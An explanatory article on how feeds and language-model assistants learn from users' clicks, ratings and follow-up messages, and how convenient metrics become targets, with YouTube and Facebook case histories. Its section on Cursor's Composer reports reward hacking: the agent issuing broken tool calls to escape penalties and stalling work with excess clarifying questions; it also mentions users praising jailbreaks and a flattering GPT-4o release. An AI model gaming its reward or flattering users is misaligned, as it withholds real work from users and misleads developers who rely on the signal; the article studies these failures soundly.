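# Systems that keep learning from their users, and what happens when they optimise what can be measured

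## What does it mean for a system to keep learning from its users?

A recommender system is software that chooses the few items a person will see from a stock too large for anyone to look through: posts on a social network, songs, news stories, products, advertisements. Unlike a search engine, it mostly works without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces modern recommenders back to the collaborative filtering of the 1990s. Most still work by finding patterns across users, so that one person's choices help to predict another's. Large recommenders today are statistical models with millions to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers fit the parameters to records of what people did when an earlier version showed them something, and keep updating them with new data while the service runs, every day or every few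 minutes. This repeated updating is called online learning.

The records are behavioural data, such as clicks, viewing time, ratings, replies and return visits. Engagement is the industry's word for such actions when a platform logs them and counts them as signs of interest. These records are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect, but they usually stand in for something else. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues at Google, 2022) notes that advertising systems often take the click as the "primary signal" of how useful an ad is to users, because usefulness is hard to measure and clicks are easy to count. A measurable quantity used in this way is called a proxy. (Where advertisers pay per click, clicks are also a fairly direct measure of revenue.) The optimisation target is the quantity that training, or the choice between versions, is meant to increase.

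### How a feed puts posts in order

Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe the feed of LinkedIn, a professional network with 1.2 billion members. When a member opens it, retrieval programs first collect candidate posts, some from her own network and some from outside. There can be a great many: *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) describes a light LinkedIn model that scores tens of thousands of candidates per request, within about a tenth of a second, before heavier machinery comes into play. The main ranker takes a smaller batch, typically 512 posts, and estimates for each the probability that this member will linger on it past a time threshold, like it, comment on it or share it. A formula then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

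score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight on that action. The system sorts the posts by score, and a final layer of business rules then adjusts the list. Other large feeds use the same design. In *UNIQUE* (2026), for instance, a "configurable fusion function" combines predictions of clicks, viewing duration and completion.

The system estimates the probabilities from the logs, but people at the company set the weights and change them often. When Twitter (now X) published its ranking code in March 2023, the weights were not in it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the company adjusted the weights so often that it stored them apart from the code and had to publish them separately. He called this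 the first time a major platform had disclosed its engagement formula. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* relays a first reading of the formula from a former Facebook data scientist, in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets.

X published working weights again on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report for a Russian security news site, also says that copying a link counts forty times as much as a like.

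The example below uses invented probabilities for three posts and only two actions, likes and replies. The weight on a like is always 0.5. The weight on a reply is first 5, as in August 2026, and then 27, as in 2023.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
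| An explainer on pension rules | 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.160 | 0.424 |
| A provocation about an election | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.695 |

The lower weight puts the photo first and the provocation last, and the higher weight reverses the whole order. Only the weight has changed; the reader, the posts and the model's predictions are the same. The real formulas have many more terms (about sixty in X's 2026 code), and each set of weights suits the model it came with, so the table illustrates how changing a weight can change the ranking but doesn't measure how X's feed changed between the two dates.

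Some of the other terms are negative. The walk-through implies a weight of −234 on the probability that the viewer will report the post. A predicted one-in-a-thousand chance of a report would take 0.234 off the provocation's score, enough to push it below zero in the first column. Users who saw the −234 figure wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predictions about one particular viewer, and that the sum doesn't count likes or reports the post has already received. Rare actions need large weights because their predicted probabilities are so small.

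### From a reaction to a changed model

Suppose the feed shows a member the pension explainer. She reads it for forty seconds and scrolls on without pressing anything.

The system first has to log this in a usable form. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built to do this. The system sends users' actions to one queue and the "features", the facts about user and item that went into the prediction, to another. Every request has a unique key, which a joining program uses to match the action to the features. The result is a training example with a label for each possible action. If the threshold for a long view is thirty seconds, her example is labelled 1 for long view and 0 for like, comment and share.

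Most labels are zeros, since people ignore most of what they see. LinkedIn's older ranker kept only a random tenth of the impressions that drew no click. ByteDance and Google also keep only a sample of these impressions, and both then apply a statistical correction so that the predicted probabilities are not too high.

The system then updates the model. For a yes-or-no action, the usual penalty for a wrong prediction is the logistic loss, which is −ln(p) if the action happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not, where p is the predicted probability of the action. If the model gave our reader a 20% chance of a long view and a long view followed, the loss would be −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. With a prediction of 80%, it would be about 0.22. Training shifts the parameters a little in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, so the model then predicts a somewhat higher chance of a long view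 when readers like her see similar posts.

Before an updated model goes live, engineers want to know whether it predicts better than the old one. Google's search ads model goes through the logs once, in chronological order, and predicts each example before training on it. This lets Anil and colleagues train on all their data and still measure the model's accuracy on examples it has not yet seen.

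Then the parameters go to the machines that serve users, and the revised model chooses the next posts. The system logs users' reactions to those posts, and the cycle repeats. From this point the system's own choices partly shape its data, and the effects of small changes become hard to trace. Narayanan gives an example from Twitter's 2023 code, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. The effect on their audience could be smaller or larger than the multiplier, he argues, and only an experiment could measure it, because a higher score changes who sees a tweet and those users' reactions change later predictions.

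### Why the updates come so fast

Tastes change, news goes stale and products sell out, so the relation that the model learned last week no longer quite holds. This is called concept drift. Liu and colleagues contrast this with language and vision, where patterns barely change over centuries, while a user's interest can shift from one minute to the next. Google's engineers make the same point about a search for yarn, where an estimate that 15.3% of searchers will click a certain shop's ad stays accurate only for a while, unlike a translation.

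ByteDance tested how much a model improves when it is refreshed more often, using a public dataset of seven days of ad clicks. They trained a model on the first five days, then fed in the other two in slices and refreshed the served model after each slice. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked example above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC rose only slightly, from about 79.4% without refreshing to 79.66% with a refresh every five hours and 79.80% with one every half hour. The gains were much larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, where AUC was 14 to 18% better than with batch training on each of seven days, though a result like that must depend heavily on how stale the batch-trained model had become.

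ByteDance deploys updated parameters for individual users and items about every minute, and those for the shared network once a day, with no obvious loss. Most of the benefit of frequent updates seems to come from knowing what a user is doing now and which items are new. LinkedIn updates its ranker daily. Update intervals for feeds and advertising therefore range from minutes to about a day.

### Late reactions, missing reactions

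Some reactions arrive late. A person may look at a pair of boots on Monday and buy them on Thursday, and until Thursday the log holds what looks like a failure. If the system trains at once, it learns from a wrong label, but waiting loses the freshness that online learning is meant to provide. Monolith keeps the features of old requests on disk so that it can match a purchase made days later to the original request. This works for purchases but helps much less with a subscriber who gradually loses interest over half a year, because no key connects the cancellation to any particular evening's videos. Stray and colleagues observe that current recommender designs struggle with such long-term outcomes.

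Other reactions never arrive. LinkedIn's ranker trains on impressions, which are posts that appeared in somebody's feed. A post that the previous model left out produces no click and no refusal. If the model underrates pension explainers and therefore shows none, the log will contain nothing to correct it. Popularity signals can make this worse. Adding them improved LinkedIn's predictions of long views by 2.5% in AUC, but a post can only become popular after the feed has shown it to people. Users may also miss items that are on the page, so Google discards many of the examples whose position makes it unlikely that the user looked at them.

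The standard answer is exploration, which means showing some items without knowing how well they will do, in order to find out. X's 2026 code can lift one post to around fifteenth place in the feed if the post has fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. LinkedIn's pre-ranking model adds a freshness bonus for the same purpose. Both measures are understandably modest, because every exploratory slot goes to a post that the model would have ranked lower.

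Even if the feed showed everyone everything, clicks and viewing time would still be evidence of revealed preferences, meaning what people's choices suggest they want. These can differ from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Our reader might open every provocative post about the election and still say in a survey that she would like fewer of them. Feeds do collect some stated preferences, through occasional surveys and "not interested" buttons, and Narayanan welcomed the high weight that Twitter gave to such negative feedback in 2023. He was also glad that Twitter's formula had no term for dwell time, because people cannot help staring at some things that they would never choose to share. By August 2026, X's formula included dwell time, with a weight of 0.004 per second.

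Endorsement is the approval a person would still give after reflection and with knowledge of the consequences. It is harder to observe than a click or a survey answer, and neither quite amounts to it. A feed can differ widely from what its users would endorse. For example, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as interest.

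### Three things that go by the name of adaptation

People say that a system "adapts to its users" when they mean quite different processes, and LinkedIn's feed happens to contain all of them.

One way a system keeps learning from its users is by changing its model's parameters, also called weights (these are different from the weights in the ranking formula). What the model learns from one member's clicks can change what it predicts for a stranger.

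A system can also learn by storing a record of each user. LinkedIn's ranker takes as input up to 1,000 posts a member has recently seen, along with what she did about each. Her feed would therefore change after a week of new clicks even if the model's parameters stayed the same, and deleting the history would undo the change.

The last is replacing one version with another after an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the metrics. Hertel and colleagues tested their new ranker against the old one this way. Time spent rose by 2.10%, and likes, comments and reshares together rose by 3.52%. The new ranker now serves most of the traffic. The gains were largest among daily visitors and statistically undetectable among new members. Here the company does the learning, because it would adapt its product to users' behaviour through such tests even if every model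 in them were frozen. It would be optimising whatever metric decides the winner.

Assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT, adapt in all of these ways, but at different speeds. Their parameters usually stay fixed during a conversation, so correcting a mistake has no lasting effect on the model itself. Developers change the parameters between releases, in post-training, the stage that turns a general language model into an assistant with particular behaviour. This stage can use users' ratings. Memory works faster. Several assistants keep notes about a user or look up earlier chats, and add that text to the model's input when it composes a reply. Developers also run A/B tests of candidate versions on live users. They do not normally update the parameters by the minute, as advertising systems do.

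Feeds and assistants are also trained differently. A feed's ranker learns only to predict clicks, and the system selects for them afterwards, through the weighted sum. When developers train an assistant on people's reactions, they commonly turn those reactions into a reward signal, a number that rates each output, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

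## How are users' reactions turned into training for a language model?

Developers usually obtain the reward signal for an assistant by paying people to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Live chats seldom produce such comparisons, because the user typically sees one answer and presses thumbs-up, thumbs-down or, most often, nothing. Contextual AI, a company that builds language models for businesses, calls ratings of single answers "singleton feedback" and says they are common, since any company can label its customer conversations by whether they ended in a sale.

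### Ratings without a comparison

One way to use single ratings is to train a classifier on them. It reads a prompt and an answer and estimates the probability that a user would press thumbs-up, and it learns from the same logistic loss as a feed's ranker. Developers then freeze the classifier and use its estimate as the reward signal, which makes it a reward model. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift away from the model's starting version, so training increases this quantity:

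reward(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting version gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Meta has trained a reward model on Love reactions, and OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a 2025 update of GPT-4o.

The classifier was trained only on answers from earlier versions of the model. A feed's ranker can only choose among existing posts, but a language model in training can learn to produce new kinds of answer, and the classifier's estimates for these may be much too high.

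Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model without a separate reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt, an answer and a label, such as "The sky is", "blue" and "True" in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced the method in *KTO* (2024) and based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) explains that, in this theory, people value an outcome against a reference point, such as their current wealth.

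*MR-Align* (2025) sets out the calculation. The reward for an answer is the log-ratio from the penalty above:

r = ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The quantity r is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was at the start. KTO compares r with a reference point z, the average r of the answers the current model would produce. A liked answer has the value λσ(β(r − z)) and a disliked one λσ(β(z − r)), where σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is λ minus the value. Developers can set λ separately for likes and dislikes, which helps when one kind far outnumbers the other.

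Suppose that λ and β are 1, z is 0, and training has doubled the probability of an answer that a user liked. Then r is ln 2, the value is 2/3, and the loss has fallen from 0.50 to 0.33. If the user had disliked the answer, the same doubling would have raised the loss to 0.67. If z were also ln 2, because the model's typical answers had gained as much, the loss would have stayed at 0.50.

In its developers' tests, KTO did as well as or better than methods that need pairs, on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The σ curve flattens at both ends, so an example whose label strongly disagrees with the model's current probabilities changes the model only a little. This gives some protection against mistaken clicks, but none against a label that accurately records the wrong thing, such as "sale made" when a customer buys something after a misleading answer.

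### The user's next message

People rarely praise an assistant, but they often ask it to try again. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Praise made up 1.25% of the messages. Another 26.5% went back to an earlier request with a correction, a complaint or more detail, and such messages made up 83% of those sent after the fifth turn. Unlike a thumbs-down, a follow-up message often shows what was wrong with the response.

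Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the message through self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Once the user has replied, the method puts her reply into the prompt as a future message that should guide the answer. The same model then scores its old answer again, token by token, without writing a new one. The training signal for token i is

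Aᵢ = ln[π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

where o is the user's reply. Tokens that look better in hindsight become more likely, and those that look worse become less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she asked for yes or no only. With invented numbers, the comma after "YES" might have a probability of 60% without the complaint in view and 3% with it, which gives a signal of ln(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0. The probability of "YES" might rise from 70% to 75%, for a signal of +0.07. Training would then strongly discourage continuing after "YES" and barely change the probability of "YES" itself. If a user receives a draft email and then asks for a multiplication, the request has nothing to do with the draft, so the two probabilities for each word of the draft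 are nearly equal and training changes little.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 conversations. They first used a subset of WildChat that others had selected for feedback, and then a random sample. The table gives the scores of one model, Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers, judged by a model) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
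| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the logged answers came from older ChatGPT models, so Qwen was learning from complaints about other models' mistakes. Imitating those answers cut the AlpacaEval score of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 37.9 to 18.9, while self-distillation raised it to 46.1.

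The method can also fit a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, judges preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time after only 50 exchanges. When the experimenters reversed the user's taste, the model soon adapted. Under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. The proof covers only the user's reward at the moment she types, not what she would endorse later. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-ups may reward misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that the method cannot separate benign signals from hostile ones.

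A message can also mix several kinds of request. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the model split each message into parts. A factual correction changes the model's default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy trains a second component, which learns when such a refinement is appropriate. An unrelated request for a poem is not used for training.

Jin and colleagues turn follow-ups into the pairs that ratings lack, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. When a user asks for a change, the model rewrites its answer to suit, and the rewrite and the original become a preferred and a rejected answer. Training then lowers

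−ln σ(β · [r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where r is the same log-ratio as in KTO, so the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The model also sees a "persona", a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which might record that she likes statistics. For requests that drew no follow-up, the model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them with the persona in view, and the best and the worst form the pair.

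OpenAI's o3 model compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original answers. Llama-3.1-8B won 32.5% of these comparisons before training on the rewrites and 52.0% after. A control version that rewrote the answers without seeing the original answer or the user's follow-up reached 46.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on what users had said. Long-term history made a clearer difference to personalisation, where the version with persona-based rewards won 61.0%, against 52.7% with rewards that ignored the persona. Ten human judges preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama about 73% of the time. Removing the quality filter, which was built on reward models, shrank the overall gain from rewrites from 23.4 points to 2.5.

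### A loop that runs on live users

Those experiments used stored conversations or simulated users. The fullest public account of a language model that learns from people while they use it comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

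Their worked example gives an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours a suggestion when p is above 25% and silence when it is below. The real formula also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to others. The update multiplies the reward for each suggestion by the change in parameters that would make that suggestion more likely, then averages the results. This average gives the correct direction for changing the parameters only if the suggestions came from the version now being trained. Such data are called on-policy. So after each update, Cursor has to send the new version to users and collect fresh reactions, which takes one and a half to two hours.

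The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want.

A programmer may accept a suggested line and still need to rewrite it a minute later. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at Tencent that learns from the finished code rather than from acceptances. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor, then waits until the programmer moves on. A larger model cuts the code that is now between those two pieces of text to a suitable length, and the result is used in training as the answer the model should have given. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

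Cursor's other model, Composer, is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. But people are harder to simulate than computers, so Cursor also trains Composer on real users, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

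Cursor's editor records how users respond to the current version of the model, and the company's systems turn billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals. A training step then adjusts all the model's parameters. Before release, the new version has to pass a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, which check whether it has become worse in unexpected ways. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. These frequent releases keep the data entirely or almost entirely on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. The signal is still noisy, and the company sees a greater risk of over-optimisation with older data, in which training pushes a behaviour past the point where it helps. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, also found on-policy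 data critical, though they tested this in two text games without human users.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no error margins. The first two measures seem close to the reactions that the loop rewards, so they are better evidence that training improved those reactions than that programmers got better software.

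### How Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model scores well through behaviour that its designers did not want. In one, the behaviour involved tool calls, which Composer has to format correctly to read a file or run a command. The training system originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so they could never bring a negative reward. Composer came to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. For Composer 2.5, Cursor also addressed this kind of error with a method related to self-distillation. The method adds a reminder of the available tools at the point of the mistake and trains the model towards the probabilities it gives when it sees the reminder.

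The other hack was harder to tell from good behaviour. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A good agent should ask when a request is unclear, but the reward never penalised asking too much, and without intervention the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function until editing stabilised, though it hasn't published the new formula. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works well because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for anything, whereas Composer's users have asked for a piece of work.

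Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every part of the production system can contain a flaw, but they argue that hacks are easier to catch there. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want to get something done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". Their own cases support this only weakly, because monitoring exposed the excess of questions and they mention no user complaint in either case. Monitoring also works in simulations. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, Cursor saw the model leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or use only the terminal, and says it sometimes adds rewards to deal with such habits.

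The argument holds for failures that users notice and report. If an edit makes a program crash, the programmer will delete it or complain, and the reward falls. But if the edit opens a security hole that nobody spots, it stays in the codebase and counts as an edit that persisted. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. In a reward hack, however, the reward does not capture what users want.

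### When reactions teach the wrong lesson

Some users praise answers that a developer would not want to encourage. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared WildChat with LMSYS, a collection of chats by people who were mostly testing models. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers came from attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and users gave the praise to coax it further. They also report that training a model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones can make it worse. Using the content of the complaints helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

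Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute much of the apparent noise to how researchers measure improvement. They built test cases with known correct answers, and revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem far more often than revisions that did not. Yet when the fix was possible only with the feedback, language models acting as judges often preferred the uncorrected answer. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had a stronger model answer LMSYS prompts again, both from scratch and with the user's complaint. A reward model that wasn't given the complaint preferred the answer that had used it only 19% of the time, while one that was given the complaint did so 48% of the time. Filters like the one in RLHI may therefore discard some genuine corrections, though a better judge would not stop users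 from praising harmful answers.

Small mistakes in reading reactions can also build up when a model trains on them repeatedly. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this with a model of 0.6 billion parameters in a simulated online shop. The model handled 30 shopping requests a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near that level. When the model judged its own work and could see the customer's words, the score peaked at 52 around the sixth day, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

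Kongsilp then gave the judging to a separate, frozen model that read only the customers' reactions. In one version, the judge scored politeness as success. It gave its top score to "thank you so much for trying to help me!", the sign-off of a customer who had asked for loafers and received nothing. Three of five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 points the next day, and never recovered.

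A stricter version first checked whether the reaction contained a clear verdict. In recorded conversations, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 points after two weeks but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though few of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had only about two accepted attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the judge that knew the outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

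In another experiment, simulated customers dealt with an airline or a retailer and could not see the database in which the agent made its changes. The judge read their reactions correctly, and their thanks were sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. It could not detect a failure from the reaction of a customer who didn't know about it. Over 30 days of learning from these conversations, a model of 1.7 billion parameters fell from completing 23% of its exam tasks to 4%.

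The experiments used very small models and simulated users, and the shopping model learned little beyond completing a purchase. Some of the decline had nothing to do with users' reactions. In the customer-service experiment, the larger model's score fell from 23% to 13% even when it trained only on true successes. Airline tasks supplied 72% of these training examples. The model's airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telephone support, which it never trained on, dropped from 32% to 10%.

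## How does a convenient metric become the target, and who adapts to it?

In Kongsilp's simulations, one experimenter decided what counted as success, but in a company that runs a feed or an assistant, several people each make part of that decision. An engineer picks the labels for a model, people at a launch meeting choose between versions, and a manager sets a team's goal. They all need a number, and the easiest to use is one already in the logs.

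A list of things the system should not do is not enough to rank content. Stray and colleagues point out that a rule against false news doesn't determine which true stories a feed should show. A company that stops ranking by engagement has to rank by something else, and most alternatives are slower or more expensive to measure. Engagement is a proxy for both what users get from the service and what the company will earn. It is only a rough guide to earnings, because better content ranking often doesn't directly increase revenue, and services funded by advertising often choose ads with a separate recommender that has its own objective.

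### Labels, launches and goals

If a model learns from clicks and the feed sorts by its predictions, people will see more of what they click. Launch decisions can have a similar effect without any training on the metric. *Inside Meta's AI Optimization Platform* (Meta, 2022) describes Looper, an internal system that ran about 700 models for more than 90 product teams. Some of the company's metrics, such as the number of people who use a product each day, cannot be traced to any single decision, so engineers cannot use them as training labels. They can still optimise these metrics by running A/B tests that vary how much weight the system gives to different inputs.

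A calculation with invented numbers shows how far this can go. Suppose a company tests 200 changes to its feed in a year, none of them designed to bring users back more often. Their effects on return visits follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. The company launches the half with a positive effect. The average of the upper half of a bell curve lies √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the middle, so each launched change adds about 0.08% on average, and a hundred of them add about 8%. Suppose also that the changes' effects on angry comments have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5 with their effects on return visits. Angry comments then rise by about 4%, although no model was trained to increase them and nobody checked them in the tests. Real tests are noisy, so a company would launch some changes by mistake and gain less. The number of changes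 is realistic, though. YouTube (2019) wrote in a blog post that it had made "hundreds of changes" to its recommendations in one year. OpenAI made a launch decision of this kind for a chatbot in April 2025, when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o after favourable A/B tests.

A team's goal matters even earlier, because it affects which changes engineers think of trying. It also gives them a reason to defend the metric, since their work looks worse when a change lowers it.

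### What each signal leaves out

The table compares the signals a feed could use. The entries on frequency, speed and cost are rough judgements and vary between services.

| Signal | How common | How fast | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Very common | Seconds | Almost none | Whether the item kept the promise of its title |
| Watch time | Every video that someone opens | Seconds to hours | Almost none | Whether the viewer regrets the time |
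| Likes, comments, emoji reactions | Uncommon, since most viewers press nothing | Minutes to days | Almost none | Silent viewers, and what the reaction meant |
| Survey answers | Rare | Minutes to about a week | Interrupts users; needs a model to fill the gaps | People who don't answer; errors and harms the viewer can't see |
| Return after a week or a month | One result per user and period | A week or a month | Cheap to log, but tests take longer | Which item brought the user back, and whether from habit or satisfaction |

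The signals at the top suit training because each one is tied to a particular item and arrives quickly. A return visit a month later may be better evidence of whether the service was worth using, but it is a single yes or no after hundreds of recommendations. Companies can train on clicks or viewing time and use return visits to choose between versions of the system.

### YouTube replaces clicks with watch time, then adds surveys

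When Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team valued video views above everything else. Business Insider reports that engineers set a machine-learning system to maximise clicks, and that views surged. The team considered this a success until it studied how viewers were behaving.

*On YouTube's Recommendation System* (YouTube, 2021) gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. He clicks on a promising title and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommendation is another fan talking, and so on until he reaches the real footage. If that takes him five clicks, YouTube logs five views. A system that found the highlights at once would have logged only one, so the worse recommendations produce the higher view count.

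In 2012 YouTube switched its headline metric from views to watch time. According to YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), the system would now favour suggestions that increased the viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on later videos. Views immediately fell by 20%. That October, The Next Web (2012) reported that YouTube was extending the principle to search results. YouTube's acceptance of the large fall in views shows that it could abandon a convenient metric, though watch time was just as easy to log.

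YouTube justified watch time by saying that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and added that longer viewing creates more opportunities for revenue. It reported that time spent on the site rose immediately. The increase showed that the system could raise watch time, but it was weaker evidence that viewers were happier, because the company inferred their happiness from watch time.

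Some YouTube engineers came to doubt that viewing time showed how much people liked a video. In *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos* (2017), a Reuters story that Arab News published, the engineer Jim McFadden recalls watching a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and realising that nothing in the data recorded how much he had liked it. He worried that too many people saw their evenings of sports highlights and make-up tutorials as a waste. From January 2017, YouTube used a measure of satisfaction in its recommendations. It surveyed nearly 10% of its 1.5 billion users, asking in one version whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "one of the worst" or something in between. It also gave less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which people press for all sorts of reasons. Reuters still described maximising viewing time as YouTube's chief goal.

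By 2021 the company had joined the two measures into "valued watchtime", the time people spend watching videos they rate four or five stars out of five. Hardly anyone rates every video, so a model predicts the rating each user would have given. YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data and checks the predictions against them. This test is sensible, but it covers only people who answer surveys. If someone closes every survey, the model predicts her ratings from other people's habits, and the company has no answers from her to correct them with.

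Surveys also can't account for what the viewer doesn't know, such as whether a video is accurate. Goodrow told Reuters that people report satisfaction with "quite a variety of things", including videos that call the moon landing a hoax. YouTube responded by letting other judgements overrule the satisfaction score. Human evaluators rate videos for accuracy and potential harm, and a model extends their ratings to the whole site. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans watched 70% less of them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to.

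Demoting videos need not reduce engagement. When YouTube pushed down salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. YouTube published no error margin, but if the figure is right, a video that increases watch time over the next ten minutes can reduce it over the following weeks, and a short test would not reveal this.

Outsiders can't tell how much weight YouTube gives each measure today. When Fortune (2019) asked about new internal metrics, YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned watch time. Its current help page, *YouTube's Recommendation System*, says the system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction.

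### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook also changed its metric in the name of users' welfare, and leaked documents make the internal argument unusually easy to follow. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people were posting less about their own lives. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), describes fear inside the company that users might eventually leave. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that product managers' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

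The new metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021), a CNN report on the same leak, describes how staff built the first version in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments than usual, to estimate how many new posts each kind of feedback would prompt. Part of the scale therefore measured how much feedback increased posting, which was the company's concern, rather than how meaningful people found it.

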